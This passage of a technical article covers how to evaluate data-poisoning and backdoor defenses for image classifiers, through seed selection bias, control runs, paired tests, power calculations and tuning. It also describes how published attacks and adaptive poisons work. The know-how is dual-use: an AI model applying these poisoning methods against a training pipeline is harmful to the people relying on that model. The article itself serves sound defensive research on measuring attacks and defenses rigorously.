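Gaps like these matter when methods differ in which classes they handle well. Three of the ten targets are automobiles, but only a tenth of CIFAR-10 images are. If an attack succeeds against 80% of automobiles and 30% of other targets under some defense, its expected success rate is 45% on these trials, compared with 35% on targets drawn evenly from all classes. Every later paper that used the same ten trials would have the same 10-point error, so their results would seem to confirm one another.

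Geiping and colleagues therefore encouraged future researchers to draw new pairs, and to draw more of them if they had the computing power. They also published their poisoned images, partly to help people develop defenses, and this makes the old draws easy to reuse. In their own 2021 defense paper, they apparently used ready-made draws for the MetaPoison test.

Results can differ even when the draws are fixed. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues include a test on the 100 draws from the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues. Their success rates match the benchmark's on ResNet-18 and VGG11, but their rate on MobileNetV2 is 36%, compared with 25% in the benchmark. The targets were the same, so the 11-point gap must come from something else, perhaps retraining or small differences in the setup.

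A sensible compromise is to develop a defense on public draws, freeze its code and settings, and test it on new draws. Results on the public draws still allow comparison with older papers. If the defense does much better on the public draws than on the new ones, that suggests overfitting, but only a large gap is detectable with few trials. With 20 independent trials in each set and success rates near 50%, the difference has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

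Repeating an experiment with new seeds doesn't show whether its results hold on other datasets or architectures. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) tested 11 techniques for differentially private training, which adds noise and can also weaken poisoning attacks. Their results were consistent with all 11 papers in the original settings, but only seven techniques fully delivered the claimed improvements on other datasets and architectures. Rerunning the original experiments with new seeds would probably have missed most of these problems.

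### Lucky seeds

*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) reports training a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds per run. Clean accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. It ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, and Picard notes that many researchers would consider a gap of that size a publishable improvement. In 500 longer runs, accuracy ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%.

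Chance alone can explain the extremes. If accuracy follows a normal distribution with Picard's mean and standard deviation, the best of 10,000 runs should reach about 90.9% and the worst about 89.1%, close to what he found. Later work also casts doubt on Picard's suggestion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Jordan in which a seed's performance on one test set had a correlation of only 3.1% with its performance on another, so a seed that does well on one test set is mostly lucky on that set.

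For other measures, a seed that does well on one test set may be more likely to do well on another. The 2026 paper examines certified local robustness, a proof that small changes to a test image can't alter its label. Over ten seeds, the share of images certified had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points and a range of 83 points. The correlation between two test sets was 96.3% in one case and 45.5% in another. These certificates cover changes to test images rather than training data, so the figures don't apply directly to poisoning defenses.

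Picard's main concern was unintentional selection. A researcher who repeatedly changes a network and keeps whatever scores better is also sampling many random outcomes. Peer review can add to the effect by favoring the highest scores among thousands of submissions.

Bethard (2022) argued in *We need to talk about random seeds* that developers of language models should optimize the seed like any other setting, such as the learning rate. He considered it risky to use one fixed seed for "replicability", or to vary only the seed when comparing the score distributions of models. More than half of the 85 language-processing papers he examined used seeds in a risky way.

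A defender who wants one good model and has validation data could train five models with different seeds and keep the one with the best clean accuracy. The defender can't choose a seed to minimize poison success in the same way, because a real defender doesn't know the target and can't check which seed protects it. An evaluator may include selection by clean accuracy, but has to repeat it in every trial and count all five training runs in the reported compute.

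### How much selection flatters a defense

If an evaluator runs a defense with several independent sets of seeds and reports only the lowest poison success rate, that rate will tend to be too low. When the measured rates are roughly normal around the true rate, the reported rate is too low by an average of 0.56 standard errors for two sets, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. Two of the standard errors in *Witches' Brew* are close to 12 percentage points, while 100 independent trials at a rate of 50% give a standard error of 5 points.

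| Seed sets tried | Average bias, standard error 12 points | Average bias, standard error 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 10.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 14.0 points | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 18.5 points | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 22.4 points | 9.3 points |

A defense that lets through 32.5% of attacks would appear to let through about 18.5% if the evaluator kept only the best of five sets. The error bars don't show this bias. A 95% interval around the best of five misses the true rate about 12% of the time instead of 5%, almost always in the defense's favor.

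The normal approximation is poor when the success rate is near zero, but reporting only the best of several sets of trials still biases the result. If the true success rate is 10%, the chance of seeing no successes is 12% with one set of 20 trials and 48% with the best of five sets.

Outside poisoning, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compares the best result over several seeds with the average result on 1,965 datasets, using AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. For random forests, which combine many randomized decision trees, the best of five seeds was 0.012 above the average and the best of 100 was 0.026 above it. Using 20 times as many seeds only about doubled this bias, as the calculation for normally distributed scores predicts. Logistic regression gave the same result with every seed, so picking the best seed added no bias.

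Tuning a defense on fixed trials creates a related bias. Suppose there are ten trials with one retraining each, the average success rate is 32.5%, and the correlation between victims that share a target is 0.64. If the same targets are hard for every configuration of the defense, the measured success rates differ only because of randomness in retraining, with a standard error of about 9 points. The best of 20 equally good configurations would then look about 17 points better than it is. Evaluating the chosen configuration on a separate set of seeds removes this bias.

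An evaluator can also introduce selection by keeping only the trials in which the undefended attack worked. This seems reasonable, because a defense has nothing to stop in the others. But if the attack succeeded partly by chance, it will sometimes fail on a second victim even without a defense. With an average success rate p and a correlation ρ between victims that share a target, the expected rate on the second victim is

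p + ρ(1 − p)

For a rate of 32.5% and a correlation of 0.64, that is 76%. A useless filter that requires retraining would appear to cut the success rate from 100% to 76%. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the trials with one set of undefended victims and measuring the undefended rate with a new set.

### Typical seeds and majority votes

Some researchers choose a typical seed instead of the best one. The main runs in *The Order Is The Message* all use seed 199, which was near the median in preliminary runs of one training method. The paper discloses this choice and gives results for six seeds. With that method, five of them learned the task within 700 epochs, while seed 555 stalled at a test accuracy of 20–25%. A median run fairly illustrates normal behavior, but it can't show how often training fails.

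Researchers can also check a published seed against new ones. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a study of the internal parts of language models, the original control experiments use seed 123. Runs with eight more seeds showed that the original result was at the median for one model and at the 75th percentile for another. In a third model, differences between seeds dominated the effect. The paper recommends at least five seeds when an effect is large or has an unexpected sign, and accepts one seed when the effect is small and in the expected direction. That exception is risky for unstable backdoors such as WaNet.

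Reporting only whether a defense succeeded in at least half of the seeds discards most of the information from the individual runs. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by changing a trained network's weights, without poisoning its data, and ran each experiment with ten seeds. For the trigger-search defense Neural Cleanse, they counted a detection only if it identified the attacker's class in at least half of the seeds. They reported a yes or no for each of 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair, and all 16 were "no".

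Under this rule, four detections in ten and zero in ten look the same. If the seeds are independent, the chance of a "yes" depends on the true detection rate as follows:

| True detection rate | Chance of a "yes" |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 40% | 37% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 80% | 99% |

If Neural Cleanse caught each of these backdoors 20% of the time, there would still be a 59% chance of getting 16 noes. The published results are consistent with as many as 64 detections in 160 runs. The difference between none and four in ten matters because an attacker who faces a 40% risk of discovery may well reconsider. Reporting "4 of 10" takes no more space than a cross and lets a reader calculate a 95% Wilson interval of 17% to 69%.

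What the ten seeds changed also matters. Eggen and colleagues give confidence intervals for nearly all their accuracy figures, but none for the clean accuracy of the networks without a backdoor. This suggests that they trained one clean network for each dataset and architecture and varied only the later steps. If so, a "no" on all ten seeds would still be a result for only one trained network.

### What to publish

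A list of seeds should state what each seed controls and where the code sets it. *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) is a good example of brief reporting. It lists the five seeds (0 to 4), the libraries that use them and the randomness that remains, and its software logs the exact library versions. The released files include results for each seed. Using consecutive seeds from zero also makes it harder to choose favorable ones.

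Reports of poisoning experiments should include the dataset indices of the target and every poisoned image, because these identify the same images even if a library update changes the random draw. Publishing the poisoned images is better, since crafting them again on another GPU may not produce identical images.

Outcomes for individual trials are more useful than another summary statistic. The 32.5% in *Witches' Brew* is 26 successes among 80 victims, but the average and standard error don't show how many of the eight victims failed for each target. Ten counts, one per target, would have let readers calculate the correlation directly. For each victim, an evaluator can publish a row with the trial, the seeds, the label given to the target and the clean accuracy, both with and without the defense. In a backdoor test, the row would give the model's ASR instead of the target's label. Picard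 suggests reporting the mean, the standard deviation, and the lowest and highest results, which is a reasonable minimum for a paper's main text.

The same file should include failed runs. Suppose a defense crashes in four of 20 trials and the attack succeeds in one of the other 16. Leaving out the crashes gives an attack success rate of 6%, but the rate over all 20 could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, depending on how the four crashed runs would have ended. Runs that finish with very low clean accuracy should also be labeled, because the network may misclassify the target as a class other than the one the attacker chose, which would count as a success for the defense.

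Before seeing any results, the evaluator should write down the number of trials and the conditions for repeating or excluding a run. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good defenses after every 20 trials, up to 100, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. The chance of declaring a difference is then about 14% instead of 5%. An evaluator who stops because of a computing budget or a deadline can report that reason, since neither depends on how well the defense is doing.

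## Deciding whether one defense is better than another

An attack may succeed less often against one defense than against another because of the defenses themselves, some other difference between the two experiments, or chance. Control runs account for the other differences, and a statistical test estimates how likely a gap that large would be by chance alone.

### Control runs

An evaluator needs four sets of victim models to judge a defense:

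| | Clean training data | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| **No defense** | Normal accuracy, and how often the target gets the attacker's label by mistake | Whether the attack works at all |
| **Defense** | What the defense costs a user whom nobody attacks | How often the attack still works |

All four sets should share the same network, optimizer, augmentation and number of epochs, so that only the poison and the defense change.

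Abad and colleagues found that most papers don't discuss what a defense does when there is no attack. In their own tests on clean CIFAR-100 data, the four undefended networks had an average accuracy of about 80%. With default settings, Metasift, which tries to select a clean subset of the training data, lowered the average to 12.6%, and AIBD lowered it to 3.6%. The data contained no poison, so the defenses themselves caused the drop. When 0.5% of the images carried a trigger, AIBD achieved a perfect average ASR of 0.0%, but the defended networks could barely classify anything.

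Clean models are also essential for testing a detector, a defense that decides whether a model has a backdoor. Abad and colleagues ran three detectors on ten poisoned models. A detector that flagged every model would score ten out of ten on those ten models, so measuring false alarms requires a matching set of clean models.

### When the training recipe gets the credit

Ordinary training choices can stop an attack as effectively as a defense. Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced four attacks on networks trained without data augmentation. They then added random crops and flips, together with normalization, which rescales the color values:

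| Attack | Baseline success | With normalization and augmentation, ADAM | With normalization and augmentation, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 42% | 51% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 37% | 12% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | not tested | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | not tested | 11% |

ADAM and SGD are two common optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights. The paper's main text gives attack success rates of 51% for feature collision and 19.09% for convex polytope (its appendix has 12%), but these results combine augmentation with SGD, so they don't isolate augmentation's effect. The comparison is cleaner for the hidden-trigger attack, whose baseline already used SGD and normalization. Augmentation seems to be the only change there, and it cut the success rate by 58 points.

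A new training-time defense whose code includes crops and flips should be compared with an undefended victim trained with the same crops and flips. If its developers compare it with the 69% baseline instead, the defense would appear to stop most hidden-trigger attacks even if the rest of the method did nothing.

A new defense should also be compared with stronger augmentations, such as mixup and CutMix. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, while CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels to match. In *DP-InstaHide* (2021), CutMix cut a patch backdoor's success rate from 98.3% to 14.1% when the attacker had patched every training image of the target class. Mixup did not work well in that setting. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) reports that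 CutMix also raised validation accuracy by 9% in its backdoor tests. A new defense that slows training or lowers accuracy should therefore do better than CutMix, which many people already use to improve accuracy.

### Attacks that never took hold

If an attack fails on undefended models, any filter or repair tested against it will look effective. Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor attack, had an average attack success rate (ASR) below 0.2% on all four of Abad and colleagues' undefended MNIST networks. AdvDoor, which uses an adversarial pattern as its trigger, had an ASR of at least 95% on CIFAR-100 but less than 0.1% on ImageNet-1K.

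A failed attack makes a detector look worse than it is. If the network never learned the backdoor, there is little to detect, and a correct answer of "no backdoor" is scored as a miss.

Partial attack failures are harder to notice. The Blended attack had an average attack success rate of 37% on undefended VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-100. A defense that left the rate at 30% would have lowered it by only 7 points. Abad and colleagues found that many papers omit the undefended rate, so readers can't calculate this reduction. An evaluator can reasonably drop an attack that fails in a separate set of undefended runs, but dropping individual failed trials introduces selection bias.

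### Two published gaps

In the from-scratch results on TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 11 times out of 25 (44%) and Witches' Brew 8 times out of 25 (32%). Both are attacks, but the same statistics apply to defenses.

Fisher's exact test gives a 56% probability that chance would divide 19 successes at least this unevenly between two sets of 25 independent trials. An approximate 95% interval for the difference in success rate runs from 15 percentage points in favor of Witches' Brew to 39 in favor of Bullseye Polytope. The data therefore don't establish which attack is stronger.

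The other example is Witches' Brew on MobileNetV2, for which Geiping and colleagues report 36% and the leaderboard of Schwarzschild and colleagues lists 25%. If the true rates were equal and the trials independent, a gap of at least 11 points would occur about 12% of the time. The two sources agree exactly on two other networks, and the chance of at least one gap this surprising in three comparisons is up to a third, so on this calculation the gap is mildly surprising at most.

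However, the calculation treats the trials as independent, even though both sets of results use the same 100 draws of targets and images. When draws are shared, a gap of the same size can be much less likely to occur by chance.

### Paired comparisons on shared trials

Some targets are easy to attack under any defense and others are hard. When two defenses face the same trials, a paired test removes this variation by comparing the outcomes trial by trial. Here is an invented result for two defenses, each with one victim model in each of 100 shared trials:

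| | Attack succeeds against B | Attack fails against B |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeds against A** | 8 | 12 |
| **Attack fails against A** | 2 | 78 |

The attack succeeds 20% of the time against A and 10% against B. In 86 trials the outcome is the same for both defenses, so these trials don't help to decide which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 14. If the defenses were equally good, each of these 14 would be as likely to favor A as B, like a coin toss. B came out ahead 12 times and A twice. A split at least this uneven has a probability of

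2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 1.3%

where 1, 14 and 91 are the numbers of ways to get zero, one and two wins for A. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives about 7% for the same success rates. Pairing also reduces the standard error of the 10-point difference from 5.0 points to 3.6.

The paired test gives different answers for different published gaps. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 trials and Witches' Brew in 8. The result most favorable to Bullseye Polytope would be that it succeeded in every trial where Witches' Brew did and in three more. Even then, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.25, so these totals can't clearly rank the two attacks, regardless of which trials each one succeeded in.

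For MobileNetV2, the probability would range from 0.1%, if all 25 of the leaderboard's successes were among the 36 in *Witches' Brew*, to about 20%, if none of them were. A list of outcomes by trial would show how surprising the gap is, but not what caused it.

McNemar's test assumes one victim per trial for each defense. With several retrainings per target, the evaluator can use a bootstrap that resamples whole targets. Suppose the attack has these numbers of successes, each out of eight victims:

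| Target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Defense B | 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Difference | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The success rates are 43.75% and 25%, a difference of 18.75 percentage points. A program draws ten targets at random from this list, allowing repeats, and keeps all 16 outcomes for each. It calculates the difference between the defenses and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences run from about 6 to 33 points. Resampling individual victims would ignore their grouping by target.

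With only ten targets, the bootstrap interval is somewhat too narrow. A t-interval from the ten differences runs from 3 to 35 points. The standard error is 7 points; it would be 17 if the two defenses had been tested on separate sets of ten targets that varied as much as these.

In a backdoor evaluation, the evaluator would pair the ASRs of models trained on the same poisoned data. If both defenses are post-training, the evaluator can apply them to copies of the same victim model, which also removes the randomness of the victim's training from the comparison.

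### How many trials a comparison takes

Power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size. For 80% power and a 5% significance level, the approximate number of independent trials per defense is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Telling 20% from 10% takes 7.84 × 0.25/0.01, or about 200 trials for each defense.

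| True success rates | Independent trials per defense | Shared trials, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 55 | 30 |
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 100 |
| 50% and 40% | 385 | 190 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 230 |

The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the outcomes of the two defenses, as in the table of 100 shared trials. Real correlations may be lower, especially when the defenses work in different ways.

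With 100 independent trials per defense, the chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 20% and 10% is only about 50%. Experiments this small also exaggerate the differences they do detect, because only larger gaps reach statistical significance. In this example, the true difference is 10 points, but the significant results would show an average difference of about 14 points.

The most demanding test in the 2021 defense paper by Geiping, Fowl and colleagues took about eight GPU-hours per trial. At that rate, 200 trials for each of two defenses would take 133 days on one GPU. Evaluators without that much compute can still publish the difference with its interval and describe the defenses as indistinguishable with the number of trials they ran.

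### Comparing many defenses at once

The 16 defenses in the benchmark by Dunnett and colleagues form 120 pairs. If all 16 were equally good and an evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, about six pairs would appear to differ by chance. The ranking would also look convincing. If each defense had a true attack success rate of 20% and was tested in 100 independent trials, the best-scoring defense would let through about 13% of attacks on average, and the worst-scoring about 27%.

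The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With a 5% level and 120 pairs, each test would need a p-value below about 0.04%. Holm's method gives the same protection against false findings and detects more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/120, the next smallest with 5%/119, and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit.

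Planning fewer comparisons helps more than either method. Someone who introduces a new defense usually needs to compare it only with the 15 older ones, which sets Bonferroni's limit at 0.33%. The 1.3% from the worked example is above that limit, but it would have been low enough if the evaluator had planned three comparisons or fewer.

A leaderboard should give an interval for each rank as well as for each success rate. One way to calculate the rank intervals is to test all pairs of defenses with Holm's correction. If two of 16 defenses are clearly better than a given defense and five are clearly worse, its true rank is between 3 and 11.

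In the main black-box transfer results of Schwarzschild and colleagues on CIFAR-10, five attacks have success rates of 9.5%, 8.5%, 7%, 7% and 6.5%, each measured on 200 victims. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between first and last place about 36% of the time, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. Every attack's rank interval therefore runs from 1 to 5. The hidden-trigger backdoor attack is first with 9.5%, but in the paper's appendix it has 4% and Bullseye Polytope is first.

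Copying errors can make a ranking wrong even when it includes rank intervals. The same researchers' leaderboard lists a 32% black-box success rate for feature collision on TinyImageNet, which puts it first, but their paper reports 2% ± 5. The 2% is more likely to be correct, because the paper uses an error of 5 points only when an attack has fewer than five successes or failures.

### Giving every defense the same tuning

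Most defenses have settings to choose, such as how many images to remove or neurons to prune. Abad and colleagues consider default settings the only fair and realistic choice, even though they put some defenses at a disadvantage.

A defense's developers usually choose its default settings to work well on their own test data, so a comparison on CIFAR-100 with default settings favors a defense developed on CIFAR-100 over one developed on CIFAR-10. Metasift had a clean accuracy of about 12% on CIFAR-100 but about 71% on ImageNet-1K, the larger and harder dataset. Its defaults may not suit CIFAR-100, but Abad and colleagues didn't test other settings, so their data can't confirm this.

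They also calculated how much each defense's attack success rate (ASR) varies between datasets at default settings, measured as the average distance from the mean. For ASRs of 5%, 20% and 95%, the mean is 40% and the score is about 37 points. A low score shows only that a defense is consistent, since one that let through 95% of attacks on every dataset would score zero, the best possible result.

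Evaluators can instead give each defense the same tuning effort, for example ten configurations or 100 GPU-hours. A fixed number of configurations favors defenses with few settings, while a fixed number of GPU-hours favors defenses that run quickly. Either limit is defensible if the evaluator chooses it in advance.

The evaluator also has to decide what information the tuning may use. Dunnett and colleagues point out that a real defender has no triggered images, so can't observe the ASR and can tune only to preserve clean accuracy. Tuning also uses up clean data. With two clean images per class on CIFAR-10, the defender has 20 images, and setting half aside for validation leaves ten for the repair. A defender could simulate an attack and tune against it, but an evaluator who allows this should use different attacks for the final test.

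Tuning on the evaluation trials can also make a defense wrongly appear better than another. Suppose a new defense has ten configurations that each let through 20% of attacks, the same share as an untuned older defense. If its developers measure each configuration on 100 independent trials and report the best result, the chance of wrongly finding the new defense significantly better rises from 2.5% to roughly 14%.

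Large independent comparisons suggest that many published improvements depend on the original setup. Dunnett and colleagues benchmarked defenses using default or published settings throughout. None of the newer pruning methods improved on the median results of Fine-Pruning, a method from 2018, although four performed about as well. Among the newer fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU beat plain fine-tuning at removing backdoors, and both lost slightly more clean accuracy. The results don't show why the older methods held up so well, but poorly suited default settings could be part of the reason.

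### Weighing attack success against accuracy and time

One defense is clearly better than another if fewer attacks get through and clean accuracy is higher. Abad and colleagues' average results on CIFAR-100, with triggers on 1% of the training images, allow this comparison for 11 defenses:

| Defense | ASR | Clean accuracy | Example of a defense that is better on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | 0.1% | 2.9% | None |
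| Trap and Replace | 18.1% | 55.2% | None |
| Metasift | 22.7% | 12.3% | Trap and Replace |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 40.2% | Trap and Replace |
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | None |
| PDB | 36.7% | 64.8% | None |
| CBD | 46.0% | 59.9% | NAD |
| Scale-Up | 62.4% | 63.2% | NAD |
| Spectral signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% | NAD |
| Compatibility clustering | 65.7% | 68.5% | None |
| BadExpert | 73.9% | 82.1% | None |

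The averages leave out failed runs, so they may not cover the same attacks and networks for every defense. Small differences, such as the one between NAD and PDB, therefore mean little. No defense beats AIBD on both measures, but AIBD's 2.9% accuracy makes the classifier unusable. An evaluator can exclude such cases by setting a minimum accuracy before the test.

Which of the remaining defenses is best depends on where people will use the model. Suppose defense A lets through 5% of attacks and lowers accuracy by 4 points, while defense B lets through 15% and lowers accuracy by 1 point. Over a million predictions, the model makes 30,000 more ordinary errors with A than with B. If the chance that someone has poisoned the data is 1%, A prevents an average of 0.001 more successful attacks. A is therefore the better choice only if one successful attack does at least as much harm as 30 million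 ordinary errors. That could be true for a system that controls access to a weapons store, but it is unlikely for one that sorts holiday photographs.

Accuracy losses are also hard to compare across datasets. Dunnett and colleagues divide the loss by the accuracy before the repair, so a fall from 93% to 87% on CIFAR-10 is a 6% reduction, while a fall from 58% to 52% on TinyImageNet is 10%.

Average accuracy can hide losses on one group. A defense that lowers accuracy by 10 points on one CIFAR-10 class and changes nothing else lowers the average by only 1 point. *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* found that many of the defenses it tested increased robustness but reduced fairness between sub-populations. Reporting accuracy by class takes no extra training and would reveal some of these losses.

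Running time is easiest to compare as a multiple of the time for undefended training on the same hardware. A defense that takes six times as long may be acceptable for a model trained once a year, but not for one retrained every night.

### What an adaptive attack adds

The augmentation experiment in *Witches' Brew* shows that testing a defense only on fixed poisons can be misleading. The poisons that Geiping and colleagues crafted without augmentation always worked on victims trained without it, but only 32.5% of the time on victims trained with it. They then added augmentation to the crafting procedure. At each step, the algorithm randomly shifted, cropped and sometimes flipped the poisons, then calculated how to change the original pixels so that the altered versions would still work. The success rate against victims trained with augmentation rose to 91.25%.

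If augmentation were a new defense, it would appear to lower the success rate by 67.5 points when tested against the fixed poisons, but by only about 9 points against the adaptive attack. With ten targets in the experiment, the 9-point reduction could easily be chance. A competing defense that cut the rate to 50% against both kinds of attacker would look worse than augmentation against the fixed poisons and better against the adaptive attack.

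An adaptive attack can fail because the defense is strong or because the attack is weak. If it does worse than fixed poisons against the same defense, the attacker has probably made a mistake. Another check is to give the attacker a much larger poison budget, because the attack should succeed at some point. Defenses being compared should face the same attack effort, measured for instance in GPU-hours or the number of attack designs tried.

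When a defense is tested against several attacks, the highest success rate is the relevant one, since a real attacker would choose the attack that works best. But picking the highest of several noisy rates makes the defense look worse than it is. If five attacks each have a true success rate of 20% and each is run for 100 trials, the highest measured rate will average almost 25%. Running the attack that scored highest again on new trials corrects this.

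Some defenses fail even without an adaptive attack. Many filters detect poisons by how much their features differ from those of clean images. Geiping and colleagues found that gradient-matching poisons were distributed like clean images in feature space, so these filters did little better than random guessing.

### The recommendations of Abad and colleagues

Abad and colleagues make 11 recommendations. Their survey of 183 papers shows how common each practice is, and their experiments show whether some of the practices make a difference:

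| Recommendation | Evidence they give | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish source code | About 80% of papers do; the comparison relied on it | Yes |
| 2. Study more defenses that act before or during training | Nearly 60% of defenses act after training | No, the count doesn't show that earlier action works better |
| 3. Use varied datasets, networks and attacks instead of simply more of them | Results change with all three | Yes |
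| 4. Combine general and specialized defenses | Some types of defense work on more kinds of data | No, they tested no combinations |
| 5. Include attacks that are stealthy in different ways | Only 9 papers measure stealth; results vary by trigger | Partly |
| 6. Report running time | About 5% of papers do; several defenses timed out | Yes |
| 7. Test the defense without an attack | Several defenses ruined accuracy on clean data | Yes |
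| 8. Test simple, difficult and adaptive attacks | Some defenses failed against simple attacks | Yes for simple attacks; they built no adaptive ones |
| 9. Tune and validate on several datasets | Default settings gave inconsistent results | Partly, since they tuned nothing |
| 10. Repeat runs and report the spread | ASR varied widely in ten trials of one configuration | Yes, but with no guide to how many runs |
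| 11. Agree on standard protocols | Their comparison took over 170 GPU-days | Plausible, but a cost estimate alone doesn't show that it would help |

The BadNets results support the simple-attack part of recommendation 8. BadNets uses a plain patch trigger, yet its average ASR on CIFAR-100 was still 93.8% after compatibility clustering. An evaluator who tested only sophisticated attacks, assuming simple ones would be easier to stop, would have missed this. The case for testing adaptive attacks rests on earlier research, because none of the five attacks in the experiments targets a particular defense in the comparison.

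For repeated runs, Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the mean with the standard deviation, the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the results) and the coefficient of variation. The coefficient of variation is a poor fit for successful defenses because it divides the standard deviation by the mean, which is near zero when a defense works. A defense with ASRs of 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 5% in five runs has a coefficient of variation of 224%, while one with 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% has 23%. The first defense would look about ten times less stable, although its ASR never exceeds 5%. All these measures also describe each defense separately, but comparing two defenses requires the difference between their results in each shared trial.

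## Cheaper experiments and what they leave out

An evaluator with limited computing time can choose an easier training setting, shorten the victim model's training, reuse other people's work, run fewer trials or use smaller images. Some of these savings only make the result less precise, but others change which attack or defense performs better.

### Transfer learning and smaller networks

In the CIFAR-10 benchmark, a victim model processes 100,000 images during transfer learning, compared with 10 million when trained from scratch. Researchers still rely on transfer learning to reduce computation. *SAGE* (2026) describes a defense that filters training data using 22 examples the defender has already verified as clean or poisoned. Its tests of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 use white-box transfer learning for feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, and training from scratch only for gradient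 matching.

In the results of Schwarzschild and colleagues, Bullseye Polytope is by far the strongest attack on white-box transfer learning, with a success rate of 85%. When the victim is trained from scratch, it succeeds in only 2.33% of trials, compared with 26% for Witches' Brew. This is because Bullseye Polytope places the poisons around the target in the feature space of one particular network. A transfer-learning victim keeps that feature space, but a victim trained from scratch learns a new one, in which the poisons may be far from the target.

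A defense that stops Bullseye Polytope in transfer learning is useful to people who reuse feature extractors. But that success is little evidence of how well the defense works when a model is trained from scratch, because there the attack fails about 98% of the time without any defense.

A small network saves time too, and it can reverse a ranking in the same way. Geiping and colleagues compared four attacks on CIFAR-10 victims trained from scratch, using a six-layer network and a ResNet-18:

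| Attack | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% | 42.50% |

Bullseye Polytope beats MetaPoison by 44 points on the small network and trails it by 39 on the larger one. Both gaps are several times their standard errors. The network may not be the only cause, because most attacks on the small network could change color values by up to 32 steps, compared with 16 on the ResNet-18. (MetaPoison had a limit of 16 on both.)

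Crafting fewer poisons also reduces computation, which is partly why Schwarzschild and colleagues chose 25 for their transfer benchmark. With 25 poisons in 2,500 images, convex polytope succeeds 33% of the time and feature collision 22%, a difference that could be chance. With 250 poisons in the same 2,500 images, feature collision is clearly ahead, at 93% to 49%.

### Shorter training and fast recipes

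Training victims for 40 epochs instead of 200 cuts training time by a factor of five without changing the network or dataset. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 epochs and reports an average success rate of 78.94% for gradient matching against airplane images on a ResNet-18. The 200-epoch benchmark reports 45% for the same attack and network. The targets differ, and other settings may as well, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of shorter training. An evaluator could measure that effect by training victims for both lengths on the same poisoned datasets.

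Shorter training can also alter the defense. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) presents a training-time defense in which a deliberately poisoned helper network finds suspicious images. The helper warms up for 3 epochs on CIFAR-10, while the threshold for suspicion gradually falls. Cutting the rest of the training to a fifth makes the warm-up a larger share of the total. If the evaluator shortens the warm-up too, the helper may not learn enough to separate the images.

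Fast training recipes save much more. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, describes a set of programs called airbench. On an A100, a data-center GPU, they reach the following average accuracies:

| Program | Clean accuracy | Time per training run |
|---|---|---|
| airbench94 | 94.01% | 3.83 seconds (3.29 after compiling the code) |
| airbench95 | 95.01% | 10.4 seconds |
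| airbench96 | 96.05% | 46.3 seconds |

Jordan puts a standard ResNet-18 run at five minutes. Larger networks take longer. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) reports 42 minutes on an A100 to train a ResNet-110 for 210 epochs, enough time for about 650 runs of airbench94.

The recipe gets its speed from changes that could affect poisoning. Its network has only seven convolutional layers and resembles a VGG, so poisons crafted on a ResNet-18 may transfer badly, as Witches' Brew did on VGG11, where it succeeded 8% of the time. The first layer is computed from a statistical analysis of the training images and then frozen, so training on the poisons doesn't change it. Training lasts 9.9 epochs, so the victim trains on each poisoned image about ten times instead of 200.

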